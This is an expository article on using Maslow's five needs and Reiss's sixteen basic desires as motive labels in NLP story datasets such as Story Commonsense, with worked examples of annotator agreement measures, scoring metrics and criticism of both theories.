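# Maslow's needs and Reiss's basic desires as labels for human motives in natural language processing

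## Labelling why a character acts: the task, the two lists and the measures

Motive labelling is a task in natural language processing in which a person or a program reads a story and explains a character's action by choosing from a fixed list of motives. Since 2018 several research groups have taken that list from psychology, using Abraham Maslow's five needs, Steven Reiss's sixteen basic desires, or some version of both.

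*Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories* (Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues, 2018) presents one dataset of this kind, Story Commonsense. In one of its stories, a band instructor tells the band to start playing and often stops the music when players are off-tone. The players grow tired and play worse. The instructor becomes furious and throws his chair. He then cancels practice but still expects the band to perform the next day.

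Rashkin and colleagues show what makes the task hard by asking why the instructor cancels practice. The last sentence doesn't give the reason, so a reader has to go back to the tired players and the thrown chair, and may still be unsure. The instructor may simply have lost his temper, or he may think the exhausted players need a night's rest, or he may hope to frighten them into playing better.

For the opening of the story, where the instructor keeps interrupting, the same researchers describe his motive in two ways. In free text, he wants "to create a good harmony". The label from Maslow's list is esteem, which covers achievement and the respect of other people. The label adds a reason why harmony matters to him, which the free text leaves open. But it omits the music, and a reader could not infer the harmony from "esteem" alone.

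Dataset builders accept that loss because an annotation scheme, a fixed set of categories with instructions for applying them, lets different people reading the same text produce comparable records. With labels, a researcher can count how many acts fall under esteem, check whether two readers chose the same category, and train a classifier (a program that assigns items to categories) on many examples of each. All of this is harder with free text. If one annotator writes "to create a good harmony" and another writes "so the band sounds right", a program that compares the words finds almost nothing in common. Rashkin and colleagues judged the usual word-overlap scores inadequate because the explanations were short and full of synonyms. They measured closeness of meaning instead, and found that an explanation drawn at random from the dataset often came fairly close to the right one.

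They nevertheless collected both forms. They argued that free text is likely to be more accessible and informative to a system's users than categories alone, and pairs of the two let a program learn which phrases go with which labels. In another of their stories, an annotator wrote that the narrator wanted "to have company", then chose love from Maslow's list and family from Reiss's.

### The two lists

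Maslow was an American psychologist who drew mostly on clinical experience. He presented his five needs in *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943) as part of a framework for later research on what motivates people in general. Reiss, a psychologist at Ohio State University, used his sixteen desires to describe how individuals differ in what they want and how strongly they want it. He based a questionnaire, the Reiss Motivation Profile, on these desires.

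| List | Label | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Maslow | Physiological | Food, drink, sleep and the body's other requirements |
| Maslow | Safety | Protection from danger; an orderly, predictable world |
| Maslow | Love | Affection, given and received; a place in a group |
| Maslow | Esteem | Achievement and self-respect; the respect of others |
| Maslow | Self-actualization | To do what one is fitted for and become all one can be |
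| Reiss | Power | To influence or lead other people |
| Reiss | Curiosity | Knowledge |
| Reiss | Independence | To make one's own decisions |
| Reiss | Status | Prestige and attention |
| Reiss | Social contact | The company of other people |
| Reiss | Vengeance | To retaliate when offended |
| Reiss | Honor | To behave in keeping with a moral code |
| Reiss | Idealism | Social justice; to be of service to the public |
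| Reiss | Physical exercise | To be physically active |
| Reiss | Romance | Sex and courtship |
| Reiss | Family | Time with one's own family |
| Reiss | Order | An organized daily life |
| Reiss | Eating | Food |
| Reiss | Acceptance | Approval; to avoid rejection |
| Reiss | Tranquility | Peace of mind; freedom from anxiety and pain |
| Reiss | Saving | To keep things and provide for the future |

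The most obvious difference is how finely the two lists divide motives. Eating lunch and falling asleep on the couch both meet physiological needs in Maslow's list, so they get the same label. Reiss's list has an entry for eating but none for sleep, although the altered list of nineteen in Story Commonsense has one. Maslow knew that the number of entries was partly a matter of choice. He wrote that "lists of drives will get us nowhere", and in the same paper he called it useless to list the physiological needs one by one, since there could be almost any number of them, "depending on the degree of specificity of description".

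Maslow's five needs also include no equivalent of Reiss's curiosity. Maslow tentatively proposed a desire to know and to understand, but he placed it outside the five and warned against separating it too sharply from them. The later, expanded version of his list has eight needs, adding cognitive needs, aesthetic needs and transcendence (motives that reach beyond the self). Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *MultivationBench*, use that version beside Reiss's sixteen desires, while Yong, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *MotiveBench*, keep the five and place each of the sixteen under one of them. Matching the two lists involves judgement. For instance, Maslow counted the desire for independence among the esteem needs, whereas Chung and colleagues group Reiss's independence with self-actualization.

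Reiss's list also changed. Grabmeier, in *fundamental goals and values identified*, announced an earlier version for Ohio State University with fifteen entries. Some had blunter names (sex for romance, rejection for acceptance), and none corresponded to saving. Even the list of sixteen seems to lack some everyday motives, such as wealth, survival and spirituality. Reiss and Wiltz answer that the sixteen are like chemical elements, and that many familiar motives are compounds of them. If they are right, the list doesn't need a "wealth" label, because an annotator should label a character's greed for money with a combination, such as status and power. But two annotators who agree that the character is greedy can still choose different combinations.

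### Three annotators and one act

Maslow also wrote that "typically an act has more than one motivation", and gave the example of eating, which people do partly to fill the stomach and partly for comfort. Datasets built on the two lists therefore treat the task as multi-label classification, in which an item may have several labels. The annotator or the program decides yes or no for each category on the list.

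One invented example can illustrate all the measures. A story contains the sentence "Nora bakes a cake for her new neighbours", and three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cleo, use Maslow's five needs to label her motive.

| | Physiological | Safety | Love | Esteem | Self-actualization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Ben | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Cleo | no | no | no | yes | no |
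| Majority | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The last row gives the majority labels, those that at least two annotators chose. Rashkin and colleagues treated labels of this kind as the correct answer when they trained and tested their programs. Nora is fictional and can't be asked about her motives, so the majority is the only standard available, but it can hide disagreement between annotators. Ben and Cleo have no label in common, yet the majority row combines love and esteem as if one reader had seen both. If each of the three annotators had picked a different single need, the act would have had no majority label.

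The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of judgements on which two annotators give the same answer. Three annotators form three pairs, and each pair is compared on five categories, which gives fifteen comparisons. All nine comparisons match on physiological, safety and self-actualization. On love only Ana and Ben match, and on esteem only Ana and Cleo, so the total is eleven out of fifteen, or 73%. Ben and Cleo share no label but still agree on 60% of their judgements, because both said no to the same three needs.

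A longer list makes this worse. Suppose the same three people had disagreed in the same pattern over two of Reiss's sixteen desires and had all said no to the other fourteen. Their percent agreement would rise to 92%, although they would agree no more about Nora than before. Some studies also report how often individual annotators match the majority label. In this example that figure is 87% for the five needs, but it is inflated because each annotator's own label counts towards the majority.

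Chance-corrected agreement deals with the easy matches. The version in Story Commonsense is Krippendorff's alpha, for which *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) gives worked calculations. The general form is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

Observed disagreement is the share of comparisons in which the two judgements differ, here 4 out of 15, or 0.27. Expected disagreement is the probability that two judgements drawn at random from the whole table would differ. The table holds fifteen judgements, four yes and eleven no, so this probability is (2 × 4 × 11) / (15 × 14), or 0.42. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.27/0.42, about 0.36. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means more disagreement than expected by chance. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw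 only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

Five judgements per person are far too few for a real estimate, so studies calculate alpha over many acts, often separately for each category. Both percent agreement and alpha are hard to interpret when a category is rare. If Ben and Cleo go on to label a hundred acts and each uses "physiological" exactly once, on different acts, they agree on 98 of the 100, but alpha is almost exactly zero. Both numbers are correct, but the percentage is high mostly because the label is rare, and alpha depends entirely on the two acts where they disagree. Rashkin and colleagues warn that uneven categories in their own data push percent agreement up and alpha down, and that neither measure allows for near misses between similar motives.

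Chung and colleagues report Fleiss's kappa, which, like alpha, divides the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The two measures differ only in how they estimate chance agreement, and the difference between their values shrinks toward zero as the data grow. For Nora's cake, kappa is 0.32. Chung and colleagues report kappa on a percentage scale, so readers can easily mistake it for percent agreement, a much less strict measure.

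### Scoring a program

Once the majority labels are in place, a program can try to recover them. The share of its yes-or-no decisions that are right would be a poor score, for the reason already seen with the annotators: a program that always said no would be right on three of the five needs for Nora, and on fourteen of sixteen desires. Researchers use precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of the predicted labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the program predicted. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

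F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a program predicts love, esteem and safety for Nora, two of its three labels are correct and it misses no correct label. Its precision is 0.67, its recall 1 and its F1 0.80. A program that predicts only love has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The program that never predicts a label has a recall of zero, and researchers give it an F1 of zero.

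Exact match is stricter, counting an item as correct only if the predicted set of labels equals the majority set. The generous program, the cautious program and Ben all fail. Scored as if he were a program, Ben has an F1 of 0.67 and an exact match of zero, even though he read the act carefully and labelled it sensibly. Wherever annotators often differ like this, a program's low score may come from the program or from the labels, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

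F1 scores from different papers may also be averaged differently. Rashkin and colleagues report a micro-average, which pools the decisions on all acts and categories before calculating a single F1. Chung and colleagues calculate F1 for each item and then take the mean. If the generous program predicts only physiological for a second act, and that is the act's only correct label, the pooled F1 over the two acts is 0.86 and the mean of the separate scores is 0.90. On real data the gap can be larger, or the pooled score can be the higher one, so ranking scores from different studies requires care.

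### Lists of motives as a value vocabulary

These measures matter beyond the scoring of story readers. A psychologist's list of motives is an obvious candidate for a value vocabulary, a fixed list of terms in which a machine could record what people want or care about. The list would work only if different labellers produced much the same record. If a machine relied on Ben's label for Nora's cake, a wish for affection, it might help her make friends, whereas if it relied on Cleo's, a wish for respect, it might praise her baking.

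High agreement would not be enough. If the only label were "wanted something", annotators would agree 100% of the time, but the label would give a machine no useful information (and alpha would be undefined, because no disagreement would be expected). The labels have to be fine enough to separate wants that call for different responses, but finer lists give annotators more ways to differ. A program's good scores can also mislead, because it can learn that "ate" goes with physiological needs and still be no use on the band instructor example. This leaves the question of how far beyond chance readers must agree, on how fine a list, and how closely a machine must match them on acts whose motive the text does not state, before the list can serve as a record of what somebody wants.

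## What the two theories claim, and what changes when they become labels

Maslow and Reiss each proposed a list of motives and a theory of how those motives work. Annotation schemes use the list but drop most of the theory. Whether this is harmful depends on which of the theory's claims the labels still rely on.

### Maslow's order of needs

Maslow's main claim in *A Theory of Human Motivation* is that the five needs are ordered by "prepotency", the power of an unmet need to push the others aside. Someone who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will want food most and may hardly notice the other three. Once they eat regularly, hunger stops driving what they do and safety becomes their main motive, followed by love, esteem and finally self-actualization.

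Maslow softened this a good deal in the same paper. He thought most people have partly met every need, and he gave admittedly arbitrary figures for an average citizen: 85% satisfaction for the physiological needs, 70% for safety, 50% for love, 40% for self-esteem and 10% for self-actualization. He also allowed for exceptions, such as people who put esteem before love or give up everything for an ideal. The softer version is more believable but harder to test, because anyone who doesn't fit the order may be an exception.

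In *Maslow Reconsidered*, Wahba and Bridwell (1976) reviewed the early tests of Maslow's theory. Ten studies had checked statistically whether people's answers about their needs fall into Maslow's five groups, and three had asked people to rank the needs. Together they only partly supported the theory. Wahba and Bridwell also found no clear evidence, except for self-actualization, that people care most about the need they are most deprived of. Studies that followed people over time did not support the claim that satisfying one need brings on the next. Many of these studies asked employees about their jobs, a rather narrow setting for studying needs such as hunger or love.

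For *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, Tay and Diener (2011) studied 60,865 people in 123 countries. People tended to meet their needs for food, shelter and safety before the others, much as Maslow expected. But the order in which they met their needs had little effect on how much they benefited. People with good relationships and the respect of others reported more positive feelings even if their basic needs were unmet. The tendency to meet basic needs first may also partly reflect national wealth, since food and safety depend heavily on where a person lives.

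The theory is far more popular than this evidence warrants. *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues, 2010) calls Maslow's pyramid one of the most "cognitively contagious" ideas in the behavioural sciences. The paper keeps a hierarchy but bases it on evolutionary biology. The revised version has no separate level for self-actualization, and its top levels are finding a mate, keeping a mate and raising children.

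Most of this criticism does not apply to the labels, because Story Commonsense and similar datasets treat Maslow's needs as unordered categories. If the majority label is love, a program that answers "physiological" is penalized as much as one that answers "esteem", although esteem is the next need up. These datasets therefore do not depend on Maslow's order being right. The doubt about whether the five needs are separate is a bigger problem for them, since annotators can hardly be expected to tell apart two needs that people do not separate in their own answers.

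### How Reiss arrived at sixteen desires

Reiss worked from questionnaires. He and Susan Havercamp wrote a long list of statements about goals and asked people how far each one applied to them. They then used factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many answers by a smaller number of underlying quantities, the factors. In the simplest version, with standardized answers and uncorrelated factors, the correlation between statements *i* and *j* is

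r(i, j) = λ(i,1) × λ(j,1) + λ(i,2) × λ(j,2) + …

where each λ, or loading, is the strength with which a statement depends on a factor. Suppose "I enjoy finding things out" has a loading of 0.8 on the first factor, "I read in order to learn" has a loading of 0.7 on it, and neither depends on anything else. The two answers will correlate at 0.56. "I like a tidy desk" depends only on the second factor, so it won't correlate with either. The researcher sees only the correlations and has to work back to the loadings. The method yields groups of statements, and it is the researcher who decides to call one of them "curiosity".

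In 1998, when Reiss's list had fifteen desires, Grabmeier quoted him as saying that nearly everything important a person wants comes down to one or more of them, "most of which have a genetic basis". The list later grew to sixteen, which suggests that his claim about its coverage was premature. The genetic claim needs a different kind of evidence, such as comparisons of twins, because questionnaire answers from unrelated people can't separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing.

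The questionnaire has measured differences between people reasonably well. Havercamp and Reiss (2003) reported that people's scores stayed fairly stable on retesting and were related to behaviour outside the questionnaire. Reiss (2012), in *The Sixteen Basic Desires*, bases his case on peer-reviewed studies of thousands of people from different backgrounds, but the two he cites are both his own work with Havercamp. The evidence that there are exactly sixteen desires is weaker than the evidence that scores are stable. Factor analysis can only group statements that somebody thought to include, and adding factors never worsens the fit, so the analyst has to decide where to stop.

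Another important limit for labelling is that factor analysis relies entirely on differences between people. If everybody agreed equally strongly with "I want to go on breathing", the answers would have no variance and the statement could not contribute to any factor, even though the wish to breathe can strongly motivate behaviour. A list of motives based on these differences may therefore leave out motives that everybody shares.

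### From a lasting trait to a single act

Reiss believes that everybody has all sixteen desires and that people differ in how they rank them. A score on his questionnaire describes how strong a desire is across someone's life, usually compared with other people, whereas a motive label records whether or not a motive applies to one act.

The label for a single act can easily differ from what a person's scores would suggest. Suppose that Nora bakes a cake for her new neighbours. She prefers to be alone and would score near the bottom on social contact, but she has just moved house and would like somebody nearby to talk to. "Social contact" would then be the right label for the cake, though a poor description of Nora. The label would help a machine respond to the cake, but her score would be more useful for planning her next holiday.

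In principle, we could score the strength of a person's desire by counting the labels on their acts. If Nora sought company in forty of her next hundred acts and most people in her position did so in sixty, we would have some evidence that her desire for company is weak. Story Commonsense has far too little data on each character for this. Rashkin and colleagues collected motives for about 56,000 character-line pairs in 15,000 stories, with roughly two characters to a story, or fewer than two acts per character. Two-thirds of the stories also have only free-text motives and no labels from either list.

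Turning the theories into labels loses two kinds of information. The first is weak desire. On Reiss's questionnaire, a low score for social contact describes a person who likes solitude, but the label has no negative form. If Nora leaves a party early to be by herself, an annotator has to record a wish for something else, perhaps tranquility or independence. The second is desire that never leads to action. Rashkin and colleagues asked for motives only where a character does something on purpose, which rules out lines such as "Alex is feeling blue". If a man misses his family all day at work but does nothing about it, his desire gets no label, even though it is strong.

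### Sixteen desires become nineteen labels

Rashkin and colleagues write that Reiss (2004) proposes nineteen categories, but the article they cite, *Multifaceted Nature of Intrinsic Motivation*, is subtitled *The Theory of 16 Basic Desires*. They don't explain the difference. Paul and Frank (2019), who trained classifiers on the same dataset, discuss many of its labels by name in *Ranking and Selecting Multi-Hop Knowledge Paths to Better Predict Human Needs*, which helps in comparing the labels with Reiss's list. The pairings below are inferences from the meanings of the terms.

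| Reiss desire | Nearest Reiss label in Story Commonsense | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Power, curiosity, independence, status, social contact, honor, idealism, romance, family, order | The same ten | None in the name |
| Eating | Food | New name |
| Saving | Savings | New name, narrower sense |
| Acceptance | Approval; belonging | One desire becomes two labels |
| Tranquility | Serenity; safety | One desire becomes two labels |
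| Physical exercise | Health | A neighbouring motive takes its place |
| Vengeance | Competition | A neighbouring motive takes its place |
| No equivalent | Rest | New entry |

Some of these changes make sense for short stories about everyday life, in which people often go to bed or see a doctor, since Reiss's list has no obvious place for either. Other changes alter the meaning more than the names suggest. Reiss's saving includes the pleasure of collecting things, so it covers a boy with a stamp album, while "savings" sounds like money in the bank.

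Vengeance has changed the most. Reiss (2004) defined it as the desire to get even, and included the desire to compete and win. The nineteen labels keep competition but drop revenge. Rashkin and colleagues also cite *Reiss' 16 Human Needs* (2013), a web page where David Straker suggests that competing is perhaps a structured form of vengeance, which may partly explain the change.

Renaming vengeance as competition helps with one of the stories that Paul and Frank quote. Erica's class has a reading challenge in which fifty books earn a pizza party, and she reads a book every day for a whole semester. The annotated label is competition. Reiss's own list would put a wish to win under vengeance, which few annotators would choose for this story. But the new name leaves no proper label for the motive of a man who slashes the tyres of someone who insulted him. An annotator might choose competition,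 which gives him the same motive as Erica, or honor, which makes his motive sound better than it is.

Splitting acceptance into approval and belonging worked badly. In Paul and Frank's version of the data, belonging appears in only 24 of 5,432 training items and 5 of 1,469 tuning items. They dropped belonging after their first comparison with earlier work, so most of their experiments use eighteen labels.

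The evidence for Reiss's questionnaire doesn't carry over to the new list. Any support from his factor analyses applies to sixteen groups of statements, in which acceptance was one desire and competing belonged with revenge. Nobody derived the nineteen labels by factor analysis. They may still be a better vocabulary for these stories, but the evidence for that has to come from how well they work with annotators.

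### One list inside the other

The third change was to arrange the Reiss labels under Maslow's needs. Rashkin and colleagues did this because they thought nineteen abstract terms at once could overwhelm an annotator. Annotators therefore chose from Maslow's five needs and treated the Reiss labels as sub-categories.

Rashkin and colleagues say that Straker's page motivated this design. The page is on Changing Minds, a website about persuasion, and ends by advising readers to appeal to the other person's most important needs. It cites Reiss's popular book *Who Am I?* for the desires. The current version lists the sixteen needs alphabetically, without grouping them under broader categories, and mentions Maslow's needs only twice, connecting acceptance with belonging and honor with esteem. Rashkin and colleagues consulted the page in February 2018, and it may have changed since.

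Even the link between Reiss's acceptance and Maslow's belonging changes when the theories become labels. *Reiss' 16 Human Needs* describes acceptance as the need for social approval and relates it to Maslow's need for belonging. In Story Commonsense, according to Paul and Frank, approval comes under esteem, while belonging and social contact come under love, so one Reiss desire falls under two Maslow needs. If a shy boy laughs at a joke he doesn't understand because he wants the group to like him, both esteem and love seem to fit.

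The two theories also disagree about priority. Maslow proposed roughly the same order for everybody, whereas Reiss held that each person has their own order. Grouping Reiss's desires under Maslow's needs doesn't require settling this disagreement, but it does assume that every desire serves one need, which isn't true of several desires.

Order, for example, means different things in the two theories. Chung and colleagues group it with safety, which suits Maslow, who thought that people want an orderly and predictable world because it protects them. Reiss's order is a liking for organization, such as arranging spice jars by height, which isn't done for protection. Once the two senses share a word, annotators can switch between them. Paul and Frank give the example "Tom lost his job", where the annotated label is order and their program predicted savings, an answer they consider correct. Order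 here reads much more naturally as Maslow's safety than as Reiss's liking for organization.

Maslow left the desire to know outside his five needs, so curiosity has no natural place among them. A scheme that nests every label under one of those needs must still place curiosity, and the top category is the most tempting choice. Rashkin and colleagues call that category "spiritual growth", which already differs somewhat from Maslow's self-actualization. If curiosity goes there, a child who peels back the wrapping on a present to see what is inside would be labeled as pursuing spiritual growth.

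In the eight-level version used by Chung and colleagues, curiosity can go under cognitive needs, and Reiss's idealism goes under transcendence. They cite the 1970 edition of Maslow's *Motivation and Personality* for the eight levels, but also say that Maslow originally discussed five and that later formulations commonly expand them. The extra levels also bring new overlaps. Predictability is part of their definitions of both safety and cognitive needs, so a farmer who checks the weather forecast could come under either.

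Independence is hard to place even with eight levels. Chung and colleagues group it with self-actualization, but their definition of esteem, which follows Maslow's, also includes it. A teenager who insists on paying her own phone bill might want to feel competent (esteem) or to become her own person (self-actualization). Honor is also a poor fit for esteem, where Chung and colleagues put it next to status and power. Reiss defines honor as keeping to a moral code, which a man can do without gaining anyone's respect, for example by returning a lost wallet anonymously.

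These mismatches matter less in MultivationBench than in Story Commonsense. Chung and colleagues ask about Maslow's needs and Reiss's desires in separate tasks and offer their grouping only as an aid to interpretation. In Story Commonsense, the annotation itself nests Reiss's desires under Maslow's needs. If every Reiss label belongs to exactly one Maslow need, the Reiss label determines the Maslow label, so agreement between the two lists can't confirm either of them. The nesting also makes it harder to interpret the finding that annotators mostly confuse Reiss labels within the same Maslow need. Those labels may be similar, but annotators who have chosen the same need also have only a few sub-categories to disagree over.

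### The lists as working taxonomies

Dataset builders can reasonably reply, as Chung and colleagues do in their Appendix A, that the two lists are "complementary operational taxonomies". They want a broad set of labels and a finer one to test whether a model can identify the general kind of motive and then distinguish between similar motives. They don't claim that Maslow's is the only valid theory of motivation or that people must satisfy their needs in a strict order.

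They also explain why they did not use a rival, self-determination theory, which Richard Ryan and Edward Deci built around autonomy, competence and relatedness. They thought three categories would be too few and too abstract for the variety of everyday behaviour in their stories. This is a sensible way to choose labels, but it is a choice made for convenience, since the number of categories a benchmark needs is not evidence about which theory of motivation is true.

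The reply works against the criticism of Maslow's order, and it makes the step from sixteen to nineteen look much less serious, because anyone may revise a working list. But if the lists are only tools, the labels can no longer draw support from the names of Maslow and Reiss, the fifty years of research on Maslow's theory or Reiss's questionnaires. They then have to be justified by agreement and usefulness alone.

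Chung and colleagues don't hold this position throughout their paper. Elsewhere they call the lists "authoritative frameworks" and write that Maslow's serves "as a theory of need priority". Priority in Maslow's sense is about what a person would want first if they lacked several things at once, and a label for the motive behind one act can't show that.

The benchmark's ethics statement warns against using it to infer real people's motives in hiring, policing, education or surveillance, and says that predictions must not be presented as "factual psychological assessments". This restriction doesn't matter for a set of labels meant to test models on fictional characters. But a value vocabulary has to describe real people, and, as the warning suggests, evidence is missing on whether a label matches what the person actually wanted.

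## The Story Commonsense annotation study and how far its annotators agreed

Story Commonsense was an early and large test of whether ordinary readers can apply the two lists consistently. Rashkin and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to annotate 15,000 five-sentence stories about everyday life, drawn at random from a public collection. Earlier projects with annotations this complex had usually relied on experts, who were reliable but too expensive for thousands of stories. The team instead split the job into small steps that workers could do separately.

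### One story through the pipeline

The paper explains the annotation steps with a story in which a narrator takes in a cousin who has nowhere to go. The cousin is a slob, and the narrator is about to kick him out. Then the cousin cooks a huge breakfast, and the narrator decides that he can stay.

Workers first listed the characters and the sentences that mention each of them. The cousin appears in all five sentences, and the narrator in the first, fourth and fifth. The researchers kept every pair of character and sentence that at least one worker marked, because any pair they dropped would be missing from the later steps.

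Four workers then judged whether the character does something on purpose in that line. If at least two said yes, the pair went on to the motive step. The cousin's second line was dropped because having nowhere to go is not an act. The line about his being a slob passed, although it describes him more than it reports anything he did. His fourth line also passed, although the narrator nearly throws him out in it and he does nothing. Rashkin and colleagues set a low threshold because the annotators at the next step could still reject a pair, and the finished annotation gives the cousin no motive in the fourth line.

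Three annotators then read the line together with everything before it. They wrote a free-text motive and chose the Maslow needs and Reiss labels closest to it. Anyone new to the task had to complete a tutorial first, since few crowd workers know theories of motivation. The appendix by Rashkin and colleagues gives the result for the whole story. ("Stability" is the dataset's name for Maslow's safety.)

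| Act | Some of the free-text motives | Maslow needs | Reiss labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator lets the cousin stay | "to have company"; "to show kinship and friendship" | Love | Family, social contact |
| Cousin is a slob | "to be slovenly"; "to be at her house" | Physiological, love | Rest |
| Narrator is about to kick him out | "to control things"; "to cause my cousin to leave" | Esteem, stability | Power, order |
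| Cousin cooks breakfast | "to prepare a meal"; "to prove himself"; "show appreciation" | Love, esteem | None |
| Narrator decides he can stay | "to extend kindness"; "to kick him out" | Physiological, love | Family, food |

Some of these answers are good and some are plainly bad. "To be slovenly" only repeats the sentence, as we might expect when a worker has to find a motive for something that isn't an act. "To kick him out" is the opposite of what the narrator decides. In the first row, the annotators explained why the narrator took the cousin in before they had read that the cousin had nowhere to go. "To have company" was therefore a reasonable guess, though the next sentence makes it less likely.

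### Labels for a third of the stories

Choosing the labels was the hardest and most expensive part. The full pipeline cost about $4 a story, while a shorter version, in which two workers wrote free text and chose no labels, cost about $1. Rashkin and colleagues therefore collected labels for only 5,000 stories, for roughly $20,000, and free text alone for the other 10,000, for roughly $10,000. Labeling every story would have doubled the total cost to about $60,000.

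The labelled stories are split equally between a development set, normally used for tuning a program, and a test set. The 10,000 training stories have no labels, so anyone training a classifier on the labels has to take examples from the development set. Of the roughly 56,000 character-line pairs with a motive, 8,762 are in the development set and 6,831 are in the test set.

The next table shows how the nineteen Reiss labels fit under the five needs and how often annotators chose each need when a character had a motive.

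| Maslow need in the dataset | Reiss labels under it | Share of annotations | Example of free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological needs | Food, rest | 13% | "rest more" |
| Stability | Health, savings, order, safety | 30% | "stay dry" |
| Love/belonging | Romance, belonging, family, social contact | 30% | "to support his friends" |
| Esteem | Competition, honor, approval, power, status | 22% | "to look nice" |
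| Spiritual growth | Curiosity, serenity, idealism, independence | 17% | "become experienced" |

The shares add up to 112%, so an annotator usually chose one need and only occasionally two.

### The agreement figures

Rashkin and colleagues calculated agreement for each category and averaged the results. They also asked annotators to label the characters' emotional reactions using the psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight basic emotions, which allows a comparison with the motive labels.

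| Labels | Percent agreement (development / test) | Krippendorff's alpha (development / test) | Match with the majority label (development / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maslow needs | 77% / 77% | 0.30 / 0.31 | 88% / 89% |
| Reiss labels | 91% / 91% | 0.24 / 0.24 | 95% / 95% |
| Plutchik emotions | 71% / 70% | 0.32 / 0.29 | 84% / 83% |

The Reiss labels look much more reliable than the Maslow needs by percent agreement but somewhat less reliable by alpha. The emotions have the lowest percent agreement but about the same alpha as the needs, so low alpha is not limited to lists of motives. Crowd workers may find it hard to agree on any mental state that a very short story leaves unstated.

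For the motive labels, the 88% and 95% in the last column add no information beyond the pairwise agreement. Three annotators who answer yes or no either all agree or split two to one. In a split, two of the three pairs disagree, and one of the three annotators departs from the majority. The share of answers that depart from the majority is therefore always half the share of pairs that disagree. For the Maslow needs, 23% of pairs disagree, so 11.5% of answers depart from the majority and 88.5% match it. The same calculation gives 95.5% for the Reiss labels, and both results match the published figures apart from rounding.

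All of these numbers come from a filtered workforce. After every batch or two, Rashkin and colleagues looked for poor work, partly by hand and partly with an automatic method based on agreement between annotators. They banned workers whose work was consistently bad and removed their answers. The filtering was sensible because some workers always gave the same answers or pasted in the same text, but an unfiltered crowd would probably agree less than the table suggests.

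### How 91% and 0.24 can both be right

The two figures for the Reiss labels are compatible because the answer to almost every question about a Reiss label is no. We can use them to estimate how rarely annotators used a typical label and how often they agreed in using it. These estimates are rough because they treat averages over nineteen labels as if they described one typical label, when some labels are much more frequent than others. For example, social contact is a correct answer about 27 times as often as belonging.

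Two annotators give different answers on 9% of Reiss judgements, so observed disagreement is 0.09. Rearranging the formula for alpha gives

expected disagreement = 0.09 / (1 − 0.24) = 0.118.

If each annotator says yes with probability *p*, two annotators answering at random disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This equals 0.118 when *p* is about 0.063, so an annotator uses a typical Reiss label on about 6% of lines.

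In each disagreement, one annotator said yes and the other said no, so in half of the 9%, or 4.5% of lines, the first said yes and the second said no. The first annotator said yes on 6.3% of lines, so both said yes on the remaining 1.8%. When one annotator chooses a typical Reiss label, a second therefore chooses it too only about 29% of the time (1.8/6.3).

The same steps for the Maslow needs, with a disagreement of 0.23 and an alpha of 0.30, give a usage of about 21% and a repeat rate of about 45%. The 21% can be checked against the published shares for the five needs, which average 22%. Here are both results as counts.

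| Out of 1,000 comparisons between two annotators | Typical Maslow need | Typical Reiss label |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 92 | 18 |
| One says yes, the other no | 230 | 90 |
| Both say no | 678 | 892 |
| Disagreements expected by chance | 329 | 118 |

The annotators agreed on 91% of judgements about Reiss labels, but two people ticking those labels at random, at the same rate, would agree on about 88%. The gap is wider for the Maslow needs, where the annotators agreed on 77% of judgements and chance agreement would be about 67%.

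We can also use the repeat rates to estimate what share of labels the majority rule discards. Suppose Ana chooses a Reiss label for an act, and Ben and Cleo each have a 29% chance of choosing it too. The chance that at least one of them does is between 29%, if they only ever choose it together, and 58%, if they never both choose it. The majority rule therefore discards between 42% and 71% of the Reiss labels that annotators choose. For the Maslow needs, it discards between 11% and 55%.

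### Acts with an agreed need and no agreed Reiss label

Paul and Frank count 6,821 lines in the test set with a majority label from Maslow's needs, but only 5,368 with one from the Reiss labels. So 1,453 lines, or 21% of those with an agreed need, have no agreed Reiss label. The percentage is the same in the development set. The cousin's breakfast seems to be one of these lines, since it has love and esteem from Maslow's list and nothing from Reiss's.

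A missing Reiss label could mean that the annotators chose different labels or that they chose none. Rashkin and colleagues don't say whether a Reiss label was compulsory. Their analysis of disagreements has an "other" entry under each of the five needs, which suggests that annotators could choose a need without choosing any of its named labels. But they seem to have rarely used "other". For three of the five needs, no two annotators chose it for the same line, whereas every pairing of two named labels occurred at least once. Most of the missing labels therefore probably result from disagreement.

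The true share of acts without an agreed motive may be larger than a fifth. Paul and Frank count almost as many lines with an agreed Maslow need as Rashkin and colleagues report with any motive (6,821 against 6,831 in the test set, and 8,755 against 8,762 in the development set). If annotators repeat each other's choice of need less than half the time, we would expect a larger gap, because three people would choose three different needs on many lines. The most likely explanation is that Rashkin and colleagues counted a line as having a motive only if it had an agreed need. If so, both counts leave out the acts that readers disagreed about most.

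Leaving a fifth of acts unlabeled is a real drawback for a value vocabulary, but labeling them wrongly is worse. A system that has narrowed the cousin's motive for cooking to love or esteem can still prompt him to say which it was, whereas one that has assigned the wrong Reiss label has no reason to check.

### Which labels annotators mixed up

Averages over nineteen labels hide the differences between them, so Rashkin and colleagues also built a confusion matrix, a table that sets one annotator's choices against another's. For each pair of annotators on the same line, they counted which label one had chosen and which the other had chosen. They then converted the counts to normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which measures how much more often two labels meet than they would by chance:

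NPMI(a, b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −ln P(a, b).

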